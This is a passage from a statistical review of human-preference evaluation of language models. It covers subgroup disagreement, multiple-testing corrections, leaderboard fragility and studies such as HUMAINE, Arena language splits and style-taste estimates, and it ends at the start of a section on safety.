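Repeated comparisons can recover average utility if the Bradley–Terry model holds for each user. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that the number of times the same user must compare the same pair of systems on the same task grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two systems. The number of combinations of user and task that the evaluator must sample grows much faster, in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$ for their most efficient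 methods.

Their approach uses an exact formula for the difference in utility:

$$u_A-u_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $p^k$ is the probability that A wins $k$ comparisons in a row, which the evaluator can estimate from users who make $k$ comparisons. With $d$ repeats, the evaluator can estimate the first $d$ terms, and the error from omitting the rest shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. One version chooses the number of repeats at random for each user and task, and gives later terms more weight to compensate for cases that stopped early. This version needs only a constant number of repeats on average.

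No method can do better than the logarithm, because with $d$ votes per rater, the evaluator can learn only the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^d$. Two populations can match on all of these and still have opposite rankings by average utility. The table of repeat agreement already illustrates this problem.

The results assume that everyone has the same slope, that the evaluator knows it, and that repeated votes are independent. For two systems with a gap of 0.005, the bound in Aiyer and Shao's proof implies at least 3 repeats if the slope is 1 but at least 27 if it is 10. All their experiments use a slope of 1.

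One set of experiments simulated five systems with a smallest gap of 0.015. When users had similar utilities, a single comparison for each user and task ranked the systems correctly, given enough users. With the most varied users, three methods needed 4 to 12 repeats, while simply averaging the estimated utilities needed 512. For a gap of 0.002, those three methods needed 12 to 16 repeats, and simple averaging needed 24,576.

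For another set, Aiyer and Shao sorted Arena prompts into 30 clusters and used the votes in each cluster to create utilities for five language models, with a smallest gap of 0.005. One comparison was again enough with the actual mix of prompts. Simple averaging needed more only after they reweighted the clusters to make the problem as hard as possible for it, and then it needed 96 comparisons. This suggests that the worst case may be uncommon, but the utilities varied only between clusters, so the experiment could not include disagreement between users about the same prompt.

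Even when the number of repeats is enough in principle, a study may need an enormous number of votes. In the hard Arena case, the best method found the correct ranking in only 60% of simulations with 3.2 million votes (32 repeats for each of 100,000 combinations of user and task). With ten times as many votes, it almost always succeeded.

A more basic problem is that repeated votes measure how consistently people choose, and the model uses consistency as a measure of stakes. One user may always reject an answer with a spelling mistake without caring much about it. Another may choose A only 60% of the time because the decision is difficult, even though a lot depends on it. If the slope varies between people, repeated votes cannot separate its effect from the effect of utility. Evaluators who need to know about stakes should also ask raters how much the difference would matter to them, although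 people may use the same rating scale differently.

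## Telling real subgroup differences from false ones

An evaluator who examines enough groups will find a difference in almost any set of votes. Some of these differences are due to chance and would vanish with new raters. Others come from careless voting, groups submitting different prompts, or fitting a model to too few votes. Two recent analyses of public votes are good test cases because both report strong disagreement between groups in enough detail to check.

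### Testing many groups

Suppose that nobody has a preference between A and B, and the evaluator divides the raters into 20 separate groups and tests each group's margin at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant preference, so the chance that all 20 do is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 64%. There is also a 15% chance that at least one group will seem to prefer A and at least one other will seem to prefer B, which looks the same as real opposed preferences cancelling out. If the evaluator repeats this for ten such pairs of systems, the 200 tests will produce about ten false positives.

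The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 20 p-values must fall below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even if the groups overlap. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never detects fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. In the 544-vote example, the difference between age groups had a p-value of 0.006. It would pass as the only planned test, or as the smallest of up to eight p-values, but not as the smallest of 20. The count has to include every comparison the evaluator looked at, even those left out of the write-up. Keeping 80% power at the threshold for 20 tests takes about 1.9 times as many votes as for a single test.

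In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran ten comparisons involving the length and formatting of answers in a study of an AI judge. One was significant at the usual level, but none survived Holm's correction. If none of the effects existed, ten tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

New votes are better evidence than any correction for multiple tests. If a difference is false, a second study has only a 2.5% chance of finding it again in the same direction at the 5% level. A real difference will usually be smaller in the second study, because the evaluator picked it out for being large. The second study should test only that group and that pair of systems, because running more tests would again raise the chance of a false finding.

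### Opposite majorities in small groups

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt and kept the four most common languages: English (26,172 votes), Polish (4,842), Russian (3,530) and Chinese (2,565). In the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the reversal rate, meaning the chance that the majorities in two groups prefer different models, was between 42% and 47%.

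The highest rate was for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. The 54 English votes favoured Opus 4, while the Polish (17 votes), Russian (10) and Chinese (5) votes each favoured Gemini. The published rate of 46.7% equals

$$2 \times \frac{54}{86} \times \frac{32}{86},$$

which is the chance of drawing one language from each side in two independent draws. Both draws can land on the same language, and then no reversal is possible, so the rate can never exceed 50%. Khalaf and colleagues define the rate for two different languages, and by that definition it would be 85%. The other four published rates follow the same pattern. With either definition, only the direction of each majority counts, so 3 votes to 2 among Chinese prompts weighs as heavily as a landslide would.

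If speakers of all four languages were indifferent between two models, each language's majority would be equally likely to favor either model. In one out of eight such pairs, the English majority would favor one model and the other three majorities would favor the other. Four of the five listed pairs show this pattern. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and if 32 of those were evenly matched, chance would produce four such cases on average. In Lee's figures, 17.6% of frequently compared Arena pairs had margins of 10 points or less, which suggests that about 45 of the 253 pairs may be close. Chance could therefore account for the whole list, although some of the reversals may be real.

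Khalaf and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, the dataset that Petrova and colleagues collected, using 15 models and four ethnic groups. The smallest group cast 1,392 votes. Spread over 105 possible pairs, that is about 13 votes a pair, against 136 for the largest group. The table shows how often these two groups would have opposite majorities if their preferences were identical:

| True win rate for A in both groups | Smallest group's majority is for B | The two groups have opposite majorities |
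|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 36% | 39% |
| 60% | 23% | 23% |
| 70% | 6% | 6% |

A reversal rate of 20% or 30% between these groups would therefore be weak evidence of disagreement unless most of the pairs were lopsided. To guard against small counts, Khalaf and colleagues limited the number of models and added one imaginary vote to each side of every pair. The added votes pull each margin towards zero but can't change its direction (8 to 5 becomes 9 to 6), so the reversal rate stays the same.

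A permutation test shows how high the reversal rate could be by chance. The evaluator shuffles the group labels among the votes on each pair, keeping the group sizes fixed, and recalculates the reversal rate. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of rates to expect if group membership had no effect on votes. If the real rate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the groups probably do differ. If raters cast several votes each, the evaluator should shuffle the labels among raters instead, so that all of a rater's votes stay in the same group.

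### Careless raters and different prompts

Careless voting creates a false difference when it is more common in one group than in another. Suppose that young and older raters both choose A 62% of the time when they pay attention, but that 10% of the young raters' votes and 50% of the older raters' votes are coin flips. The measured win rates will be 60.8% and 56%, and in a large study the gap will be statistically significant. Coin flips move a group's win rate towards 50% but not past it, so they can make one group's preference look weaker than the other's, but they don't make the groups appear to prefer different systems. To check for careless voting, the evaluator can give every group the same control pairs, in which one output is plainly worse, and compare how often each group picks the worse one.

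Petrova and colleagues screened their participants during the conversations. A language model flagged single-word messages, repeated pasted text and other signs of low effort, and flagged participants received advice on how to improve. Participants with three warnings had to leave the study, and they made up less than 1.6% of the sample. This screening catches people who make no effort in the conversation, but someone can write full messages and still vote carelessly. A rule about short messages may also affect some groups more than others, so evaluators should report removals by group.

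Evaluators should not remove raters for disagreeing with the majority. If 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B, that rule would remove everyone who prefers B and raise A's win rate to 100%.

Differences in prompts are harder to rule out because they can produce opposite majorities in groups with the same tastes, as in the earlier example where young raters brought more coding prompts. The evaluator can add a term for the task to a regression, or reweight the votes so that both groups have the same mix of tasks. In that example, weighting coding and writing equally removes the gap, since each group's win rate becomes 50%.

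Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues chose their own topics, so the age differences it found may partly reflect what each age group talked about. Each message went to both models at once, which makes the comparison between models fair within a conversation but doesn't ensure that young and older people had the same conversations. Reweighting by task would help, but the groups may also differ within a task, for example by writing different kinds of coding prompt, so only using the same prompts for both groups would remove the problem entirely.

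### Too few votes for too many systems

The Bradley–Terry model can make a shortage of votes look like strong preferences. If system A wins its only vote against system B, and no other votes connect them even indirectly, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, because a larger gap always fits that vote better. The same happens whenever the systems can be divided into two sets such that no system in one has beaten or tied with a system in the other. Software usually still reports finite scores, but their size depends on when the fitting stopped or on a built-in penalty for large values.

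Even when the scores are finite, chance spreads them out. Suppose that 52 systems are equally good and that the votes fall evenly on all pairs. The table gives approximate results on the usual scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one:

| Votes in the group | Votes per system | Standard error of each score | Typical gap between highest and lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,923 | 8 points | 36 points |
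| 5,000 | 192 | 25 points | 110 points |
| 500 | 19 | 79 points | 360 points |

The smallest group seems to have the strongest preferences, although nobody in these groups has any. With 50 votes, the approximation fails because many scores become infinite.

### Does language divide Arena voters?

Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena's overall ranking is largely misleading because it averages across groups with conflicting preferences, above all speakers of different languages. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models.

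Their opening evidence is that 72% of decisive votes cancel. The same share would cancel if every voter had a 64% chance of choosing the more popular model in each pair, so the figure carries no information about groups. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, which raises the share.

The same applies to their finding that the overall ranking gives the winner a probability of 70% or more in only about a tenth of votes. If the typical pair really splits 64 to 36, an accurate model should rarely give either output a probability that high.

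They also describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, citing the 50-point gap on Arena's website. They convert that gap to a win rate of 53% instead of 57% because their conversion table uses powers of $e$, although their scale is defined with powers of ten. In their own ranking of the 52 models, the first scores 1144 and the fiftieth 876. That 268-point gap implies a win rate of 82% on the usual scale, or 66% by their table, so the first and fiftieth models in these data are far from equal under either conversion.

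The central claim is that splitting the votes by language gives much sharper rankings, with a spread of scores 100 times larger. The overall scores run from 867 to 1144, a spread of 277 points. A spread 100 times larger would be 27,700 points, or odds of about $10^{69}$ to one on the usual scale. No set of votes could establish a preference that strong, but a spread that large can easily appear when scores are diverging to infinity.

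Moondra and colleagues fitted a separate ranking to every group with at least 50 votes. That minimum is too low to link all 52 models into a single network, which takes at least 51 comparisons. They acknowledge this problem with an example from Italian creative-writing prompts. Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat one of Amazon's Nova models, but no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted ranking still orders all four models. Llama 4 Maverick and o3 both rank above the Nova model, and GPT-4.1 mini ranks last.

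They compared the language groups with random groups, whose scores were much less spread out. This is the right kind of check, because a random group of the same size is equally affected by having few votes. However, they don't state how they drew the random groups or how many votes each contained. If the random groups were larger, their scores would be less spread out for that reason alone. Group size could also explain why grouping by task made little difference, since there are only ten task categories but 116 languages.

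They then scored each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it. A small group will do well on this test even if its members vote at random. With 50 votes on 50 different pairs, the ranking model can usually place each winner far above the loser, and so predict almost every vote with near certainty. A fair test would hold some votes back. Khalaf and colleagues held back a fifth of theirs, and found that a mix of models chosen on the rest of the pooled Arena votes had a win rate about 6 points lower on the held-back votes, even though they had far more votes for each model than most language groups have.

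For similar reasons, the finding that five rankings cover over 96% of votes is not evidence of five kinds of voter. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts its winner with enough confidence. Two rankings in exactly opposite orders would cover every possible vote if the gaps between their scores were large enough.

The data don't identify voters, either. Three enthusiasts could have cast all the votes in a small language group, and their personal tastes would then look like the tastes of everyone who speaks the language.

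Some of the disagreement may well be real. The top five models in the overall ranking move by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families, and Grok-4 comes last in the Afro-Asiatic family. But noise also moves models. In a language with 2,500 votes, each score would have a standard error of at least 35 points, while only 42 points separate second place from tenth in the overall ranking. The votes that Khalaf and colleagues held back are better evidence. When they chose a mix of models to suit the worst-served of their four languages, the lowest win rate among the languages rose on those votes as well. Part of this gain may come from less overfitting, since the drop between the votes used to choose the mix and the held-back votes also shrank from 6 points to 2. An analyst could settle the question by fitting a ranking to half the votes in each of the largest languages and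 checking whether it predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

### Results that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every combination would have taken far too long, so they used a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models' scores. They then dropped the votes with the largest effect, refitted the scores exactly and checked whether the order had changed. Every change they reported is therefore real, although the search may have missed others.

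*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, an article in The Decoder, reports that removing 2 of Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to swap the ranks of two models. Both votes were defeats of GPT-4-0125-preview, by models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing them lifted it above GPT-4-1106-preview. (The article describes the swap the other way round, but deleting a model's defeats can only raise its score.) Changing the top model took the removal of 61 of 24,469 votes on Search Arena and 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues, who ran the study, think MT-Bench is sturdier because it uses expert raters and carefully written prompts. They also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores, so a clearer leader on MT-Bench could be part of the reason.

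When two models are nearly tied, removing a few votes can reverse their order. If A leads B by 5,001 votes to 4,999, removing three of A's votes puts B ahead, but the confidence interval already shows that the order is uncertain. Counting the votes that must be removed to change a result is more useful when errors might all favour one side, as with coordinated voting, because a confidence interval does not allow for that. The same check works for a difference between groups. In the 544-vote example, dropping the 19 votes that most support the age difference would make it non-significant. If one or two raters had supplied those 19 votes, the evaluator should not rely on the result.

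A vote with a large effect may reflect a real preference rather than a mistake. A language model used as a judge classified both of the Chatbot Arena votes as atypical, but a small group with unusual tastes would also cast atypical votes. Deleting such votes would hide the preferences that a subgroup analysis is meant to find.

### Using repeated runs as a baseline

Two sets of judgments can differ substantially even when the judges haven't changed. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 fixed prompts three times, using the same instructions and the setting meant to minimise randomness. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a 100-point scale, but an average of 21.2% of prompts switched between win, loss and tie from one run to another. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost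 cancelled out in the overall score.

Yorke then told the judge to put accuracy first, and 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. Repeating the accuracy-first version also changed 19.3% of its own outcomes. Subtracting the average of the two baselines leaves 6.7 points as the effect of the instructions. Without the repeated runs, the full 26.9% would have seemed to be that effect. Each version needs its own baseline, because versions that asked for a verdict without any reasoning changed only 2% to 7% of their outcomes when repeated. These rates apply to two closely matched models, and a more uneven pair would probably produce fewer changes. Repeating the original instructions changed the outcome for 43% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

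Comparing a group of human raters with itself shows how much disagreement to expect by chance. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 young and 1,000 older raters. The evaluator first measures how often 500 young raters and 500 older ones favour different systems on the same prompt, then repeats the comparison between two random halves of the young raters and between two random halves of the older ones. If the age groups disagree on 27% of prompts and the random halves on 21%, age accounts for about 6 percentage points. All the comparisons should use the same number of votes, because smaller samples disagree more often by chance.

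### A checklist for subgroup findings

Before reporting that two groups differ, an evaluator should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Does the difference survive a correction for every group and pair of systems examined, or appear again with new raters?
- Does each group have enough votes on this particular pair, from enough different people?
- Did the groups do equally well on control pairs, and did all raters stay in the data regardless of whether they agreed with the majority?
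- Does the difference remain when both groups judge the same prompts, or at least the same mix of tasks?
- Do the group's own scores predict held-back votes better than the overall scores do?
- Is the difference larger than the one between random groups of the same size?
- Does it remain after removing any single rater's votes?

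## What has been found for helpfulness and overall quality

Several large studies have measured preferences for general-purpose systems and recorded information about the raters or their prompts. They provide fairly good evidence that groups differ in how strongly they prefer a system, and suggestive evidence that groups prefer different systems. None of them documents a case where preferences between two named systems were evenly split overall but groups had opposite preferences.

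### Age and the ranking of systems

The main evidence on demographic groups comes from HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Each participant talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns and then gave five verdicts, including one on the overall winner. The study's 119,890 verdicts come from about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per participant. Its 22 groups cover the United States and the United Kingdom. Each country has three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups, and there are three political groups in the United States and five in the United Kingdom.

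Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank. This was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

These averages would be above zero even if all groups had the same preferences, because ranks vary by chance and a move in either direction counts as positive. If all 28 models were equally good, a model's rank would differ by about nine places on average between two independent rankings. If each model's score were one standard error above the next, the average difference from chance would still be about one place. The intervals around the lower-ranked models overlap heavily, so many of the models are close together.

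Comparing the three characteristics is more informative than looking only at the 2.8-place shift for age. The groups were of similar size, so chance should move ranks by similar amounts for age, politics and ethnicity. If chance accounts for no more than the 1.3 places found for ethnicity, at least half of the shift for age is real. A comparison with random groups of the same size would show how much is due to chance. But even a real shift of three places may reflect only a small difference in preference if it occurs where many models have nearly equal scores.

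The clearest example is Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral:

| Age group | Rank in the United States | Rank in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 1st | 2nd |
| 55 and over | 5th | 10th |

The largest contrast, from first to tenth, is between young Americans and older Britons, so it combines differences in age and country. Between young and older people within the same country, the fall is four places in one country and eight in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead rises with age and ranks first among older people in both countries.

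These ranks imply that some groups prefer different systems. Young Americans rank Magistral above Gemini, and older Americans reverse that order. In the United Kingdom, only one model ranks above Magistral among the youngest group, but nine do among the oldest, so at least eight models change places with it. These reversals are in estimated scores, not tests of particular pairs. With about 2,200 comparisons in a group, the margin between two evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points before partial pooling, so some of the eight reversals could easily be near ties in both groups.

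Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have talked about different things. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. The subjects of the conversations varied much more than their purposes. Health was the most common, at 12.9%, followed by sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts. The published data include these labels, so an analyst could reweight the age groups to the same mix of subjects and see whether Magistral still falls.

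Another possible explanation is that young and older people value different qualities. Across all participants, Magistral ranks second for how smoothly it handles a conversation but seventh for task performance and reasoning. If young people give more weight to conversational flow when they choose an overall winner, Magistral would do better among them even if everyone agreed about its strengths and weaknesses. Researchers could test this too, because each participant judged both qualities as well as the overall winner.

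Ties can't explain the changes in rank. The oldest group called a tie in 12.5% of overall verdicts, and the youngest in 9.7%. If each tie counts as half a win, a 60% win rate among decisive votes becomes 58.8% in the oldest group and 59.0% in the youngest. The age gap in ties is larger for task performance, where the rate rises from 32% to 39%. For communication style, the rate stays between 17% and 20% at every age.

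Petrova and colleagues also checked whether combinations of characteristics, such as being both older and a Democrat, matter for tie rates. Combinations explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between cells of the table. The highest figure, for politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom, depends partly on very small cells, including one with 26 comparisons. More importantly, two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer opposite systems, so the check doesn't show whether separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics are enough to describe what people prefer.

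Age made much less difference in a study of professionals. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 advertising, marketing and strategy professionals to compare short insights and campaign ideas from 16 models. The researchers balanced briefs for 100 brands across participants, so the age groups judged similar tasks. The models' Bradley–Terry scores were close, implying that the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time.

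Bhat and colleagues report that the age groups between 25 and 64 rated the models similarly. GPT-4o came first among people aged 18–24 and those aged 65–74, but these groups supplied only 192 and 97 comparisons. Non-binary participants supplied 128 comparisons, which produced scores as far as 0.85 above and below the average. If all 16 models were equally good, 128 random votes would typically produce highest and lowest scores about that far from the average, so these scores are not evidence of a preference.

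Agreement between the larger groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. The three age bands from 25 to 54 together supplied about 9,600 comparisons. With 3,200 in each, two bands would have to differ by about 14 points on a given pair of models for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by more once the analyst allows for repeated votes by the same person. The study could therefore have missed the 12-point gap between age groups in the running example. Its results make very large age differences unlikely among these professionals on this task, but they don't contradict HUMAINE's findings for the general public.

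### Countries and values

Participants in the creativity study seemed to differ by country. Australians and Britons tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. If this held up, it would be a difference in direction. But nobody has tested it, and with 16 models so close together, countries with the same tastes could easily have different favourites by chance.

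To learn whether people in different countries want different things, a study needs many people in each country to judge the same outputs. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the 2024 collection of conversations mentioned earlier, has 1,500 participants and answers from 21 models. It is of limited use for this purpose because each prompt has only one rater and 99% of its 27,172 comparisons are in English.

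*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study for Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples chosen to match each country's population. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a list of 60, translated where necessary, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses by hand: two that expressed opposite values and one that was balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

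Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, and an emphasis on economic and physical security versus personal autonomy. As an example of the first, when a user writes about struggling with a loss, one response might draw on the person's faith while another says that healing takes time. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along the relevant contrast and averaged each person's scores.

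In all five countries, most people's averages were near the balanced middle, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. A person's country therefore does not predict their preferences well, and comparing only national averages would miss most of this variety.

But some of the spread must be due to chance. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two contrasts, so a participant saw about 14 of these prompts, or seven for each contrast if they were split evenly. The average for someone who picked at random among the three selected responses would vary around the middle with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A population of such people would also have a single peak at "balanced" and members in every corner of the chart. An analyst could separate taste from chance by scoring each person on half of their choices and checking whether the score predicts the other half.

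The survey used responses written to differ in values, but responses from real systems may not differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models and found that, in English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and towards personal autonomy. When they drew four answers from one model, on average only 15% of sets included a traditional answer.

If an evaluation finds no difference between two groups of raters, the evaluator can conclude that the groups agree about the systems compared, but not that they want the same thing from a system. Suppose that religious users would much prefer an answer that mentions faith, and that neither A nor B ever gives one. Religious and secular raters may then both split evenly between A and B, but a third system that sometimes mentioned faith might divide them sharply.

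Zhang and colleagues show the same problem in training. They used a language model to choose the answers that a person with given values would prefer, then trained other models on those choices. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers, from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the desired values hardly more often than before. When the candidates were instead four answers from a single model told to represent diverse values, the trained models beat the originals in 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that votes on similar answers contain little information about differences in values, even if the answers come from many systems. It doesn't measure how people differ, because an automated judge made the choices.

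Community Alignment, a public dataset built with the second method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so an analyst can see how much people disagree about the same prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, which is enough to look for latent groups. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. But the responses come from models that were told to vary their answers rather than from two competing products, so the dataset can't show which of two named systems a group would prefer.

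### Tastes in style and in ability

If groups do disagree about real systems, style is a likely reason. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft by an economist at the University of Toronto, analysed 85,257 English-language votes from Arena, cast in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. The model divides the appeal of an answer into parts. For user $i$, prompt $p$ and system $m$, the utility of the answer is

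$$U_{ipm} = \beta_i(p)\cdot X_{pm} + \lambda_i(p)\cdot X_m + \xi_m + \varepsilon_{ipm}.$$

$X_{pm}$ describes the style of the answer, such as its length and formatting, and $X_m$ describes the system's abilities, such as its results on benchmarks. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the user's tastes, which depend partly on the prompt. The term $\xi_m$ is any other quality of the system that all users value, and $\varepsilon_{ipm}$ is random variation. If two answers differ only in that one contains emojis, the user's log-odds of choosing the one with emojis equal that user's taste for emojis.

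Caoui assumes that each taste follows a normal distribution across users, and estimates its average and standard deviation. The last column of the table follows from that assumption:

| Difference between the answers | Average taste | Standard deviation between users | Users who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System scores 10 points higher on an intelligence index | 0.34 | 0.08 | Nearly all |
| Longer answer | 0.69 | 1.10 | 74% |
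| Contains a table | 0.21 | 0.85 | 60% |
| More bold text | 0.10 | 0.68 | 56% |
| Positive tone | 0.05 | 0.43 | 55% |
| Contains emojis | 0.09 | 1.18 | 53% |

Users barely differ in how much they value ability, and almost none dislike it. Their tastes in formatting and tone vary widely around averages that are close to zero. By these estimates, if two answers were identical except for emojis, the one with emojis would win about 52% of decisive votes overall. A user whose taste for emojis is one standard deviation above average would choose it 78% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below average, 25%. An evaluator with a few hundred votes would find no statistically significant effect, even though many users had strong and opposite preferences.

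The estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution, because the data contain few votes from each person. There were about two votes per user in 2024 and about 1.2 per session in 2025, when the site identified users only within a session. As shown earlier, single votes on one pair of outputs can't reveal how much raters differ. Caoui estimates these differences by using many different outputs, the "both are bad" option and the assumption that tastes are normally distributed. That assumption also affects the estimated direction of people's tastes, because a normal distribution with a small average and a large spread always has many people on each side of zero. If some users loved emojis and the rest didn't care, the estimates would still show nearly half of users disliking them.

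The broad contrast between style and ability is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the same method shows preferences varying widely for style but hardly at all for ability. The contrast was found among Arena's visitors, who are more technical than the general public and ask for more help with code and mathematics. The study has no data on their age, country or any other characteristic, so it can't show who likes which style.

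The effect of a system's ability on people's preferences depends more on the prompt than on the person judging. Systems that score higher on knowledge tests do better on every kind of prompt. Systems that score higher on coding tests do better on coding and mathematics prompts, but worse on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information seeking. An even split between a strong coding system and another system may therefore arise because each is preferred on different tasks, even if people mostly agree with one another.

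The systems differ enough in style for these tastes to matter. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24%, while Anthropic's models rarely used any. Systems from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, and Anthropic's wrote relatively short ones. Two systems of similar ability could therefore split the vote evenly while one appealed to people who like long, structured answers and the other to people who don't.

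This may also help explain why Bhat and colleagues found such small differences between models and between groups. They instructed every model to reply in one concise sentence of plain text, without lists or emojis. That is a sensible way to compare ideas, but it removes most of the style differences that Arena users seem to disagree about.

### The missing case of a hidden split

A convincing example of a hidden split would need two named systems, an overall margin close to zero with a narrow interval, and two groups of raters with significant margins in opposite directions. Each of the studies above lacks at least one of these. HUMAINE reports ranks by group but doesn't test individual pairs, and in its clearest reversal, between Magistral and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini is very probably better liked overall. The creativity study has only about 92 comparisons per pair, so most of its pairs would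 show no significant difference simply because there are too few votes. Community Alignment doesn't compare named systems, and the Arena votes used for the style estimates include no information about the voters. The Arena language splits discussed earlier compare named systems but have too few votes per pair.

The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that such splits are rare, because researchers who publish leaderboards usually report scores for each system and seldom examine individual pairs that are evenly matched. Although opposing preferences would cancel exactly only by coincidence, tastes as varied as those Caoui estimates would often make them nearly cancel among systems of similar ability.

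HUMAINE's public dataset is the best place to look for a first case, because it combines named systems with each rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The most promising pairs match Magistral with the other models just behind the top two overall. These include xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and the intervals around the overall scores of all three models overlap closely. Magistral does much worse with older raters, so it may well beat one of the Grok models among younger raters and lose to it among older ones. The published ranks are consistent with this but don't establish it.

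The direct votes on such a pair would not be enough. About 24,000 comparisons spread over 378 pairs give an average of 63 per pair, although the algorithm that chose the pairs favoured close ones. With 63 decisive votes split equally between two groups, the groups would have to differ by about 35 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An analyst would need to fit scores to all the votes in each age group, so that comparisons with the other 26 models also count. With the two countries combined, this would reduce the detectable difference between the youngest and oldest groups to about 16 points. Showing that each group prefers a different system would require an even larger difference.

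Searching all 378 pairs would also turn up false cases. A safer plan is to use the existing data to choose one pair, then collect new votes on it. By the earlier calculations, detecting a 56/44 split between the youngest and oldest groups would take about 272 new raters from each group, and showing that their preferences are opposed would take about 544. Both groups should judge the same prompts. The models in HUMAINE date from 2025, so an evaluator might prefer to test current systems with similar differences in style.

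### How much demographic labels explain

Researchers disagree about how useful demographic groups are for studying differences in preference. Petrova and colleagues argue that developers who rely on feedback from young, technically minded users will build systems that suit those users and neglect others, and that breaking results down by age shows this. The opposing view is that labels such as age and nationality reveal little about what an individual wants. The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports this view, since answers varied widely within each country. So do the varied tastes of the seven story readers mentioned earlier, although seven people are too few to show how much of that variation any label would explain.

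Both claims can be true of the same votes. In the running example, young raters choose A 56% of the time and older raters 44%. Age then explains only 1.4% of the variance in votes:

$$\frac{0.06^2}{0.25} = 0.0144.$$

An analyst who knew a rater's age could predict a vote correctly 56% of the time instead of 50%. Much of the remaining variance is chance, so it is fairer to compare the effect of age with the differences between individuals. If two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance between individuals' win rates is 0.025, and age explains about 14% of it. The rest is variation within age groups.

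Although age group predicts an individual's choice badly, the same difference is large enough to change which system a company should choose for a particular audience. If a million older users each made one choice, 560,000 would prefer B and 440,000 would prefer A, so offering only B would suit 120,000 more of them than offering only A.

Labels are also practical because, as shown earlier, one vote per person is enough to test for a difference between labeled groups. Finding people who dislike emojis would require several votes from each person, or a question about emojis asked in advance. Recorded characteristics are therefore usually the easiest place to start when checking whether a system neglects some of its users.

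Demographic breakdowns are not enough, because the users whom a system serves badly may not share a demographic label. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because many users still preferred the older model's style. A breakdown by age or country might not have identified those users beforehand. If the two age groups in the example each contain people with strong preferences in both directions, giving system B to every older user would still disappoint a large minority of them.

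None of these studies measures how well age, country and other demographic labels together explain the variation between individuals. HUMAINE has too few comparisons per participant to measure this. Community Alignment is better suited because it has dozens of comparisons per annotator and subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. An analyst could estimate each annotator's tastes from half of their choices, then test whether those estimates predict the other half better than the annotator's demographic labels do.

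## What has been found for safety

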